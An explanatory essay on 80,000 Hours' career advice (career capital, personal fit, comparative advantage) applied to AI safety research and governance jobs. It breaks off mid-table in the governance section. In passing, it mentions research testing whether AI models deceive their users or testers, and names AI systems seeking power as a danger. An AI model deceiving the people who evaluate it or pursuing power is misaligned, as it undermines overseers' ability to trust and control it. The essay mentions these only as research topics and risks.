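# 80,000 Hours on career capital, personal fit and comparative advantage in AI safety careers

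## What 80,000 Hours is and what it means by career capital

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd, who studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, and Will MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy, founded it after giving a lecture in 2011. Todd writes in *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to its current career guide, that five of the 30 or so listeners decided to change their plans completely. Donors fund all of the organisation's work, and it now has more than 50 staff.

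More than 3,000 readers have told 80,000 Hours that they changed career path because of its advice, but such reports have proved unreliable before. When the research analyst Ajeya Cotra followed up some of the most important cases in its 2018 evaluation, several people, asked in more detail, said 80,000 Hours had played a much smaller part in their decision. Cotra estimated that the evaluation had overstated the organisation's influence by a factor of two, according to *Our mistakes*, a public list of errors that 80,000 Hours maintained until early 2023.

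The website holds the career guide and a library of career reviews, which each assess one career path. 80,000 Hours also runs a podcast, a video programme, a job board, one-on-one advising and a headhunting service for employers. In its May strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, with the website aimed mostly at the younger end.

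80,000 Hours drew on global health research in its early work. It has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it still covered many causes for years after that. In April 2025 it narrowed its focus, as it explained in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and the organisation thought it could plausibly arrive within a decade, before laws and norms had settled. The dangers named in its 2026 strategy are AI systems that seek power for themselves, small groups that use AI to seize power, and engineered pandemics.

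The job board kept a broad focus longer than the rest of 80,000 Hours. In July 2026 its manager announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours still lists junior jobs in those fields, mainly for their career capital, because it hopes that the people who take them will learn things they can later use on AI.

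### The five components

In *Career capital*, a May 2026 chapter of the 80,000 Hours guide, Todd defines career capital as anything that accumulates and puts a person in a better position to make a difference or find a fulfilling career. He divides it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and runway, which is how long someone could live comfortably with no income.

One of his cases illustrates three of these. Daniel Ziegler left university able to code and wanting to do AI safety technical research. He emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how best to get in (a connection). He then spent six weeks with a housemate reading 20 to 30 papers on deep reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, and practising implementing the main algorithms (a skill). The code he put online showed employers what he could do, which makes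 it a credential in Todd's broad sense, where a reputation or a past achievement counts as much as a degree. OpenAI's safety team hired him as a research engineer before 2020. This is one success chosen by people who recommend the approach, so it shows that the route existed but is weak evidence of the odds today.

Two hypothetical examples illustrate character and runway. To assess how a job at an AI company might affect their character, someone might ask whether the colleagues and incentives there would make it easier or harder to speak up about a danger. An engineer with a runway of nine months' living costs saved can take a low-paid three-month fellowship and still have half a year to look for work afterwards.

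### "Build useful skills"

When 80,000 Hours launched a series of articles on skills in February 2024, it summarized its advice on career capital as "build useful skills." "Useful" covers both what the job market pays for and what the most pressing problems need. *Our new series on building skills* argues that networking and gaining credentials both become much easier for a person who already has something to offer.

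The series covers eight skill sets:

- policy and political skills
- organisation-building
- research
- communicating ideas
- software and tech skills
- engineering
- experience with an emerging power, such as China
- expertise relevant to a top problem

Some of these are transferable skills, which stay useful when a person changes employer, role or field. Almost every organisation needs managers and people who can write. Specialised career capital is deep knowledge of a single problem, which leads to fewer opportunities, but often the most important ones. The list is not meant to be complete. 80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference* advises readers to shortlist nearly anything they could excel at, and gives the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger, who started out as a bodybuilder.

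An older objection to putting skills first comes from the blog post *The career and the community* (2019), which argued that people often become influential through their career capital more broadly, not primarily through their skills. That seems right for government, where rank and contacts determine who is heard. It applies less to technical research, where a newcomer can show good work directly.

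### Advice that readers kept over-applying

The early guide favoured flexible career capital, which is useful in many jobs. Readers responded by going into consulting, software engineering and tech startups. By December 2017 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best early choices for people focused on its top problems. It accepted part of the blame because it had put too much emphasis on flexibility and had listed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a career ranking. It actually thought that specialised capital in a priority field is usually more valuable, and that a job with immediate impact often builds it.

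A year later, the old article was still online and still misrepresented the organisation's views. Two drafts meant to replace it remained unpublished, and only about one full-time member of staff was working on written content.

A later 80,000 Hours article, also titled *Career capital*, favoured specialising, except for people who are early in their careers or very unsure where they fit. 80,000 Hours stopped updating that series in 2023 and directed readers back to a revised career guide. In February 2024 it reported the opposite problem, that many readers now undervalued career capital and were seeking impact right away.

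In the 2026 guide, Todd warns against both mistakes. He describes Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight from university, stopped advancing, and then spent several years in the corporate world to get the training she had skipped. To avoid the reverse error, he says that two years at the consultancy Deloitte before a nonprofit job make sense only if they lead to a significantly more senior nonprofit job than two years at the nonprofit would have. He also writes that people who already have a graduate degree or long experience often wrongly assume they need another degree to enter policy. Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years when she won a place on the Horizon Fellowship, which moves people into US technology policy, and within two years she was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19.

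The guide came out as a book on 26 May 2026, according to *Your Biggest Lever*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Todd. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* lists two new chapters on AI.

### Which skills AI should make more or less valuable

Ten years ago, 80,000 Hours told a lot of people to learn to code. Todd now says it is much less clear whether people should, and in 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* he tries to work out what to recommend instead.

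Todd starts with bank clerks. Cash machines cut the number of clerks per US branch from 21 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total employment of clerks rose for two decades while the job shifted from counting money to talking to customers. Online banking then reduced the number of clerks. Todd thinks partial automation raises the value of whatever machines still can't do, but near-total automation eliminates that value. He supports this with a model from the research institute Epoch AI. If AI becomes able to do every economically important task in the early 2030s, wages in the model rise tenfold until about 2037 and then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether people will remain necessary for that last 1%, which nobody knows.

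Routine office work ranks worst: accounting, translation, standard legal and financial analysis, and much writing and graphic design. Language models learn from internet text, which includes many examples of this work. Reinforcement learning then improves them fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in maths and coding. Demand for some of this work is also fixed; for example, people file one tax return a year however cheap it gets.

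On the other side, Todd tells readers to look for skills that are valuable today and have at least two of four properties:

- They are hard to automate, because the work is messy, takes months or years to judge, or needs a human for legal or social reasons.
- They complement AI, like choosing which problems to give it and checking what comes back.
- They produce something people would buy far more of if it were cheaper, such as healthcare.
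- Other people can't learn them quickly.

Plumbing has the first property but does poorly on the rest, and its starting pay is lower than in most graduate jobs. An electrician who specialises in data centres does better. Todd picks out management, operations, policy and communications as transferable skills. The specialist skills he lists are machine learning, AI governance, information security, knowledge of an emerging power, and AI hardware.

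Todd himself gives a reason to be cautious about such a list. In 2017, experts expected that social skills and creativity would be automated last, but people now use chatbots for therapy and poetry. His criteria are also in tension. He wants skills that others are slow to learn, but he prefers skills that are quick to learn relative to their value, and he calls eight years of medical school much riskier than it used to be.

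### Train first, or start now?

That tension is about time, which a simple calculation can illustrate, though it is not 80,000 Hours' model. Suppose a person has T working years left and produces one unit of good a year. They could instead spend the first year training, produce nothing that year, and then produce 1 + g units in each remaining year. Training produces more good overall if (T − 1)(1 + g) is greater than T, which means g must be greater than 1/(T − 1). With four years left, training has to raise annual output by more than 33%, and with 20 years left, by more than about 5%. For n years of training, g must be greater than n/(T − n).

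| Working years left | Gain needed from 1 year of training | Gain needed from 4 years of training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 400% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% |
| 30 | 3% | 15% |

Todd's own calculation fits the top row. He writes that even over a five-year horizon, someone who spends a year becoming 30% more productive for the next four will get more done than someone who works all five years at the original rate (4 × 1.3 = 5.2, against 5).

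The window can be short because of retirement or because of AI. A 61-year-old who plans to retire at 65 has four years. A 25-year-old who expects AI to take over the relevant work in four years has the same window, though that figure is a guess.

The calculation leaves a lot out. People also learn on the job, so only the extra learning from training should count. Some people who postpone doing good never do it. A credential can also raise pay without raising ability. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Todd cites, found that the final year of college adds roughly 30% to earnings and each earlier year only about 6%, which looks more like a reward for the certificate than for anything learned.

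The February 2024 launch included the claim that whether to do a PhD in machine learning "doesn't depend (much) on your AI timelines". In the table, the case for a four-year doctorate depends greatly on them. The claim could be defended on the grounds that doctoral students produce some research while they study. It could also be defended on the grounds that someone unsure about timelines should average across them, and the long ones contain most of the working years.

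Todd's more recent thinking makes the second defence harder to rely on. In a May 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, the current approach stops yielding gains and progress stalls, potentially for several decades. He reported an argument that the fast scenario deserves extra weight because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter more.

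Extending the illustration shows how much that weight matters. If having four years left and having 20 are equally likely, a four-year doctorate has to raise output by 50% to be worthwhile. If each year in the short future also counts five times as much as a year in the long one, it has to raise output by 150%. A doctorate that opens a whole new class of jobs might meet either threshold, but the answer depends partly on timelines. 80,000 Hours has moved in this direction: a podcast episode on how not to lose one's job to AI includes a segment urging caution about starting long training such as PhDs and medicine.

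Todd advises younger people to generally aim at the middle scenario, and says established people, who have less career capital left to gain, can concentrate on the fast one. His reason is that a new graduate can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help "maybe like 10 times, 100 times more", though those figures are off-the-cuff guesses. He said a person's best year for impact is when their rising ability crosses the falling leverage of AI work. More precisely, if impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability is growing by the same percentage each year as leverage is shrinking, so someone whose ability has levelled off would have the most impact now.

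### Does productivity peak at 40 to 50?

Much of the case for patience rests on a claim in the 2026 chapter that most people's productivity peaks between 40 and 50. The main evidence is a large US study by Fatih Guvenen and colleagues, in which average earnings peak around age 50 and more than double between 25 and 55. But pay can rise with seniority even when output does not. Todd also notes that the average S&P 500 chief executive is 55, and that Americans in their sixties are over four times as likely to sit in Congress as those in their thirties. These figures reflect when boards and voters give people power, which matters for governance careers but doesn't measure productivity.

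Studies of creative and scientific work come closer to measuring output, and they find a much wider range of peak ages. Dean Simonton's 1988 review put the peak around 30 for pure mathematics and theoretical physics, near 40 in many disciplines, and in the late 40s or 50s for history and philosophy. These findings are consistent with the claim that "most people peak in middle age", but not with a single peak decade for most fields. AI safety researchers could well peak at the early end of the range, because the field is young and partly mathematical. Todd notes that people reach the front of brand-new fields faster because there is less expertise to acquire.

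The figures on growth are more useful for someone deciding whether to train. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that Todd cites, US workers' earnings grew by about 6.5% a year between ages 18 and 24, 3.3% between 25 and 34, 1.9% between 35 and 44, and 0.1% between 45 and 54. A 50-year-old who plans to work until 65 needs a gain of about 7% to justify a year of training, and is unlikely to get it by staying in the same line of work. Changing fields might provide it, but these averages can't show whether it does, because they combine people who switched with people who stayed.

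## Personal fit and comparative advantage

Training is useful only if a person turns out to be good at the work it leads to. 80,000 Hours calls this personal fit. *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of its current guide, defines it as how well someone can expect to perform, if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field.

An older article, 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, turns this into a ratio: a person's long-run productivity in a job, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. That gives the formula

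total impact = average impact of the job × personal fit

If the average policy researcher produces 10 units of good and one applicant would be 1.5 times as productive, that applicant would produce 15. This is true by definition if impact is proportional to productivity. But the claims that fit varies a lot and that a person can estimate it before taking the job need evidence.

To show how much fit matters, 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who expects to be average in option A but in the top 30% in option B. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average person, B could be the better choice even when the average impact in A is up to twice that in B. 80,000 Hours applies the same formula to career capital, because people who do well in a job build a better reputation and gain more contacts.

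### How much people differ

The guide cites a study of leaders in a range of fields, in which the top 10% of performers made about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. On average, performers in the top 10% therefore contributed about five times the overall average, and those in the bottom 50% contributed about 0.3 times.

Most jobs are less extreme. Todd and Max Daniel, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reviewed the research for 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). They found that in many regular jobs, the top 10% produce around a quarter of the output, or 2.5 times the average each. In a sample from the startup investor Y Combinator, by contrast, around 1% of founders held 80% of the equity. Their full write-up, *How much does performance differ between people?*, adds that among successful bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the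 *New York Times* list more than 25 times longer than the median.

Skill can produce gaps like these when a task has many steps that must all go right. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will finish the whole task 60% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only 35% of the time. But luck and popularity also produce large gaps, as when scientists cite a paper mainly because others already cite it.

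80,000 Hours argues that some of the variation is almost certainly due to skill, so a job that fits better improves a person's chance of ending up near the top. Its clearest evidence comes from science. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict how much people later publish, and one paper found that early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. This evidence is encouraging for someone considering technical research but has little bearing on policy or management.

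### What selection tests can predict

To show how hard prediction is, the guide reproduces a table of the tests employers use to choose between applicants. The figures come from *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a reanalysis of earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). Each figure is a correlation between people's test scores and their job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

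| Selection method | Correlation | Share of variation in performance it accounts for | Chance that the higher scorer of two people performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 18% | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Match with interests | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 4% | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52% |

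The last two columns are illustrative calculations, not results from the study. The share of variation is the correlation squared, and the final column assumes scores and performance both follow a bell curve. By this calculation, a structured interview, in which the interviewer rates every candidate against traits fixed in advance, puts two candidates in the wrong order more than a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

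Most of the underlying studies compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. Supervisors rate inconsistently, which lowers the correlation, and Sackett and colleagues corrected for that. For work samples, where candidates do a short piece of the job, the correction raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.33.

Earlier researchers had usually also corrected for the fact that people who already have a job tend to be more alike than the people who applied for it, since a narrower range of scores lowers the measured correlation. But they estimated the size of this effect from studies of applicants and then applied it to all studies. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had typically chosen on some other basis, so the effect there was probably small. Dropping the excessive corrections and using newer data cut the estimate for work samples from 0.54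 to 0.33, and for structured interviews from 0.51 to 0.42.

In its older article, 80,000 Hours used the earlier research and reported that the best predictors correlate with performance at about 0.5 to 0.65. The guide now uses the lower figures. These may be slightly too low, since Oh, Le and Roth have pointed to conditions in which studies of existing employees do need a sizeable correction. Sackett's team accepts that such conditions can occur but thinks it implausible that they are typical.

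The values also vary widely around the averages. In their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the middle 80% of values for structured interviews between 0.18 and 0.66. Combining methods helps, and a composite of six predictors reached 0.61.

The figure for experience comes from *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 81 samples. Even experience in relevant tasks or occupations correlated at only 0.07 with performance in the new job, though experience was somewhat more predictive when people had just started. In Heller's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance*, Van Iddekinge says of experience that "the way employers measure it now does not appear to be very effective", but he doesn't conclude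 that it is useless.

### Is fit too hard to predict to be useful?

If the best performers produce five times the average but nobody can predict who they will be, the gap gives a person no reason to prefer one job over another. Todd makes this point himself in the 2021 review. Similarly, lottery winnings are very unequal even though every ticket has the same chance of winning.

80,000 Hours replies that when differences are large, even slight predictability matters a great deal. The following rough calculation, which is not the organisation's own, illustrates this. Suppose output follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that 80,000 Hours found usually fits such data better than a power law, and someone scores in the top tenth on a test that correlates at 0.42 with the logarithm of output. In a field where the top 10% produce half of the output, that person can expect to produce about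 2.3 times the average, compared with 5 times if the test were perfect. In a regular job, where the top 10% produce a quarter, the figures are 1.5 and 2.5 times. With a correlation of 0.07, the person can expect less than 1.2 times the average even in the more skewed field.

So the best evidence that someone will probably do a job well is worth roughly a factor of two, and only for people who score very well. That is enough to decide between two jobs of similar importance, but not to make up for one having a tenth of the other's impact. This supports 80,000 Hours' advice to find a few high-impact paths first and then choose among them mainly by fit.

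### The ladder of cheap tests

The guide's practical answer is to stop introspecting and run experiments, starting with the cheapest:

1. Read the relevant career reviews and ask AI chatbots what the jobs are like (2–5 hours).
2. Speak to someone in the field (2 hours).
3. Speak to a friend to get an outside view (2 hours).
4. Speak to three more people in the field and read one or two books (20 hours).
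5. Do a project, such as volunteering, a side project or a round of job applications (1–4 weeks).
6. Take a work placement, an internship, a trial position or a course of graduate study (2–24 months).

The first four steps add up to 26 to 29 hours, less than a working week. 80,000 Hours often meets people who want to try out economics and apply straight away for a master's degree, when they could have started by reading a textbook. It tells readers to rank their options, then list the uncertainties most likely to change the ranking, and stop investigating when their best guess stops changing or their time budget runs out. A choice as hard to undo as medical school can justify months of investigation.

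People can also estimate their fit from their track record. If half of a graduate class goes into academia, a student in the top quarter of the class might guess that they would be in the top half of academics. According to the older article, the student's real prospects are a little worse, because some of their good results may have been luck. 80,000 Hours also suggests asking people in the field for their opinion and averaging five or more answers.

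80,000 Hours bases the ladder on research into hiring. It reasons that if structured interviews and work samples best predict job performance, people should ask those who hire in a field what drives success there, and then get as close as possible to doing the work. That's sensible, but the studies looked at employers choosing between applicants for one job, whereas a person on the ladder is choosing between jobs. A friendly chat with a researcher also isn't a structured interview. 80,000 Hours dismisses interest-based career tests as weak predictors, but their correlation of 0.24 isn't far below the 0.33 for work samples.

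The top step, a trial position, has the least evidence behind it, though 80,000 Hours says that one lasting a couple of months can be ideal. An older summary gave job tryouts a correlation of 0.44, but Sackett and colleagues set that figure aside because it came from a 1972 report on the petroleum industry that gave no details of the procedure. A trial probably reveals more than a conversation, since it is the job itself, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much more.

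Short tests of the work can also show whether someone would hate it. The 80,000 Hours newsletter *High impact roles hire differently* describes a five-hour editing test its writer took for another organisation. After an hour, the writer had a headache and a sense of dread about AI governance, and withdrew. Rejection is harder to interpret, because it often means only that someone else was a better fit. The writer has turned down several qualified candidates for every person hired.

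### Carlie and Dave

Personal fit concerns one person at a time. When several people are choosing between the same few jobs, the best choice for each can depend on the others. Todd worked through this in 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* He wrote it for the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. His example has two people and two roles, with the numbers standing for units of impact:

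| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If places are unlimited, both should choose outreach, for a total of 11. Outreach is each person's single-player advantage, meaning the job in which they would have the most impact if nobody else adjusted to their choice.

Now suppose each role has only one place, and a second person in either adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is worse at it than at outreach, and worse at it than Carlie. In 80,000 Hours' usage, research is Dave's comparative advantage, the job in which he adds most considering the roles Carlie could take. It is also the job he fits less well, since he is 50% as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach.

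This rule compares differences. Moving Carlie from outreach to research loses 5 units (7 − 2) and moving Dave loses 3 (4 − 1), so Dave should move.

Economists usually define comparative advantage differently. David Ricardo, who developed the classical theory in 1817 to explain trade between countries, compared how much of one good each country gives up to produce a unit of another. By that measure, Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach per unit of research (7 ÷ 2) and Dave gives up 4 (4 ÷ 1), so Carlie would do the research. Todd's article does not include this calculation. The two rules give different results because they suit different situations. Ricardo's countries can divide their labour in any proportion and trade the results. Carlie and Dave each fill one whole job, and the table measures both jobs in the same unit, so the best arrangement is the one with the higher total.

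Ratios matter again if the roles are complementary, that is, if each makes the other more valuable, as marketing does for events. Todd models this in an appendix by multiplying research by outreach, and finds that Dave should still do the research (7 × 1 = 7, against 2 × 3 = 6 if Carlie does it). But the appendix gives Dave 3 for outreach, where the main example gives him 4. With 4, the second product is 8, and Carlie should do the research. The right allocation therefore depends on whether the two people's contributions add or multiply, which someone choosing a job will rarely know.

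Todd's other main example concerns earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. There are 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, and each person doing direct work costs $2:

| Type of person | Value in direct work | Donations if earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all the Daves earn, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, their $80 pays for the other 40 people, who produce only 60 units. So the Daves should earn the money, even though each Carlie could earn twice as much. Ricardo's ratio gives the same answer here, because a Carlie gives up $1.33 in donations per unit of direct work and a Dave gives up $2.

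### An engineer and a graduate

A hypothetical case shows how this might apply in AI safety. An experienced engineer and a recent graduate are looking at the same organisation, which has one research place and one management place:

| Person | Research | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 6 | 5 |
| Graduate | 5 | 1 |

The engineer is better at research than at management, and better at research than the graduate, but should still manage. With the engineer managing and the graduate doing research, the total is 5 + 5 = 10. If they swapped roles, it would be 6 + 1 = 7. The engineer loses only 1 unit by managing instead of doing research, while the graduate would lose 4.

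If the graduate will take the management job regardless, a second manager adds nothing and the engineer should do research. Often the engineer won't know what the graduate will do. Suppose that if the engineer chooses management, the graduate switches to research with probability *p* and otherwise stays in management. Choosing management then gives an expected total of 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and choosing research gives 7. Management is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

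### When other people's choices matter

80,000 Hours gives three conditions under which comparative advantage is most likely to differ from single-player advantage:

- Extra people in a role add less and less, or the roles are complementary.
- People respond to one another's choices.
- The skills people have don't match the skills the community needs.

On the first condition, Todd notes that in a large population one more person hardly changes the value of the next, so comparative advantage may matter more within small teams. The second depends on whether people learn what is needed, act on it, and agree about what matters. Prices handle much of this in ordinary markets, but mostly not in charitable work. For the third, suppose a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, but 70% of its members are best suited to research. Some of the surplus 20% might do more good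 in operations.

Comparative advantage is easiest to apply between two people who know each other. In 80,000 Hours' early days, Todd and a colleague named Matt were each considering either running the organisation or earning to give to support it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though earning to give might have been the better choice for him if he had considered only his own strengths.

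Most applicants are competing with strangers, and 80,000 Hours suggests that they put these questions to hiring managers:

- How much impact would I have in this role?
- How much would your other candidates have?
- What would they do if they didn't get the job?

An applicant can put a number on the first two questions by asking what annual donation the organisation would value as much as hiring them, and what donation it would value as much as hiring the runner-up. If the answers were $200,000 for the applicant and $150,000 for the runner-up (both invented figures), hiring the applicant would be worth an extra $50,000 a year. The answer to the third question can change whether the applicant should take the job, which is more worth taking if the runner-up has an excellent alternative and less so if they would otherwise do nothing useful.

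These answers will be rough, because a manager who wants to fill a post has a reason to be encouraging, and even good interviews often produce the wrong ranking of candidates. The number of estimates needed also grows quickly, from four for two people and two roles to fifty for ten people and five roles. Todd therefore advises starting from single-player advantage and adjusting only as far as the evidence about other people allows.

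People also compare themselves with the wrong group. Someone who could earn more than most people may conclude that they should earn to give, although people already doing direct work could earn even more. Todd says that some of these direct workers could donate over $500,000 a year. Analytical people likewise choose research without noticing how many others in the community are analytical. The opposite mistake is to compare oneself only with friends. Someone whose friends are all excellent at operations may decide that it isn't their comparative advantage, even though the skill is still rare in the wider community. The right comparison can also change, since a skill that is scarce now may be common in five years.

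Todd published the article as research notes to get feedback, and said 80,000 Hours was "pretty uncertain about many of the findings", including how best to define the terms. He offered a formula that he called very rough. It adds a person's ordinary personal fit and their fit relative to the community, then multiplies the sum by the role's potential for impact and career capital.

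## What it advises for technical research and governance work

80,000 Hours applies these ideas in its career reviews. Its review *AI safety technical research* covers scientific and engineering work meant to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously. The review is undated, and parts of it are old. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the review, read it aloud in a podcast episode, *Career review* (2023). Its estimate that around 300 people were working on the problem dates from 2022, and its median salary for software engineers around San Francisco, $222,000, dates from 2020. Someone has since updated a few names, including that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which was renamed in 2025. 80,000 Hours' main page on AI careers, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, still linked to the review in September 2026, so readers will take it as current.

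### Four kinds of research job

Empirical researchers experiment on existing AI models, for example by testing whether a model will deceive its users. Most of their work is programming. Theoretical researchers use mathematics and careful reasoning to work out what properties a safe system would need. In both kinds of research, leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, while contributors carry the projects out. 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit matters more than the type of role.

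| Role | Background | PhD | Test of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contributor | Very good programming; machine learning helps | Often unnecessary, and an engineering job may teach more | Reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, or add a complex feature to a major machine learning library in a few weeks |
| Empirical lead | Research judgement and theory, with less programming | Practically the default, though contributors can move up | Be able to get into a top-20 machine learning PhD |
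| Theoretical contributor | Strong maths or theoretical computer science | Common, but not always needed | Have been capable of getting into a top-10 PhD in either subject |
| Theoretical lead | The same, plus the ability to set a research agenda | Usual, and required in academia | As for other leads; some people lead empirical work first |

The two tests for empirical contributors come from employers (Google DeepMind and a hiring manager at Anthropic) and appear to date from 2023 or earlier. The PhD test is demanding because getting into a top-20 programme probably takes a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference, which can require a year or two as a research assistant.

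Hilton thinks the main benefit of a PhD is practice at setting and carrying out a research agenda. But a PhD takes four to six years, can be isolating, and depends heavily on a supervisor whom the student can't easily judge in advance. He recommends trying a project or an internship before committing.

Another reason Hilton gives AI timelines little weight in this decision is that a student can drop out if AI advances faster than expected. He also thinks the differences in impact between roles are usually larger than the impact lost to delay. But he was writing when 80,000 Hours thought transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s. Someone who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will finish between 2031 and 2033, after Todd's fastest scenario would have ended.

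80,000 Hours also lists drawbacks. Jobs are hard to get, partly because the field is short of managers, and most of the jobs are around San Francisco or London. Good solutions may not exist. Researchers disagree so much about what could work that anyone in the field can find a colleague who thinks their project is useless or even increases the risk.

### What engineers, mathematicians and everyone else are told

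80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical contributor roles "right now", even without a background in machine learning. Elsewhere in the same review, Hilton writes that many roles need good machine learning engineering skills and that preparing can take several years, although exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Applying still makes sense as a quick test, since it takes a few days and retraining takes months. But the advice isn't evidence that most engineers who apply will get in.

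80,000 Hours says that someone very strong in maths or theoretical computer science is probably a good fit for theoretical work, but there are few jobs. As of 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was one of the few organisations hiring theoretical contributors. It was open to people with no research background, and looked for applicants who were creative, had experience with proofs or algorithms, knew a broad range of maths and computer science, and had thought a lot about AI alignment. To test their fit, a mathematician could spend 10 to 100 hours reading about one problem and another 10 to 100 trying to come up with new ideas. One suggested problem is how to get an AI system to report honestly what it knows. A mathematician who needs a job soon should probably learn to program as well.

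80,000 Hours tells people without quantitative training that they will need some. Those who have never programmed may still be suited to it if they like breaking problems into parts, testing hypotheses and getting details right. They can start with a short Python program, which takes less than 20 minutes, and go on to calculus, linear algebra, probability and a small neural network that recognises handwritten characters. 80,000 Hours says the best test of fit for many people would be an ordinary machine learning job. A 45-year-old lawyer would have to give up a lot to try that, and would do better to look at governance first.

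### Does engineering skill still open the door?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the review doesn't discuss this change. The change affects both of the employers' tests. An applicant with a good coding agent might reproduce a paper in far less than a few hundred hours, so employers can learn less about the applicant from the finished code.

AI could change the job itself by reducing the share of time spent coding. Suppose an engineer spends 70% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The same work then takes 37% of the time (30% + 7%), and the share that isn't coding rises from 30% to 81%. These figures are invented, but whenever AI speeds up coding more than the rest of the job, more of an engineer's value comes from choosing the right experiment and noticing when a surprising result is a bug.

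Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, described a similar division of labour in a talk at Stanford in June 2026, which the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *Anthropic科学家* (2026). He uses Claude, the company's AI model, every day to write code, draw charts and check for bugs. But he tells young researchers to question AI's conclusions and not to let it write their first drafts, because he thinks people work out their ideas by writing. This is one scientist's account of his habits, and his employer sells the tool. He was talking about science in general.

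Safety research may be harder for AI to do than most other research. Todd says AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check much of the programming in an experiment, but it is less able to check whether the results show that a model is deceiving its testers or only that the model misunderstood the question. AI may therefore take over a contributor's implementation work well before it can replace a lead's judgement.

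Engineering skill is therefore probably still a way into the field, but a "strong software engineer" now has to be closer to a research lead. Hilton had already noticed that the boundary between the two was blurring at some large companies. An engineer could adapt the old test by reproducing a paper in a week with AI's help, then using the time saved to check whether the result holds for a different model. An employer would learn more from a written explanation of what broke and why than from the code.

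Formal qualifications matter less for entry than the review's section on PhDs might suggest. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists funded or free programmes for outsiders, most of which don't formally require a PhD or earlier machine learning publications. However, these conditions only cover who can apply and are weak evidence of who gets a place. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that a PhD followed by an academic career is still a safe path if AGI arrives within three years, since a single prompt might soon outdo two years of someone's research. He still recommends going into AI safety and policy.

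### Governance and the skills that carry over

AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. Cody Fenwick, who wrote 80,000 Hours' main review of it, thinks it could be the highest-impact option for many people but warns them to be very careful not to make the threats from AI worse. 80,000 Hours lists the review's last update as August 2024. A condensed version, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, divides the field into government, research, industry, advocacy, auditing and international work.

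Three newer 80,000 Hours reviews go into more detail. *Technical governance* mentions a vote in January 2026, *AI policy in the US government* looks ahead to the midterm elections, and *AI policy and strategy research* refers to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which took that name in November 2025.

US chip export controls show why governance needs technical people. In October 2022, the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips above a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. The officials needed someone who could foresee how a chip designer would respond to the rule.

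| Background | What carries over | What has to be learned |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A law degree helps with senior government jobs; administrative law is useful in research | How AI systems work and which policies people are proposing |
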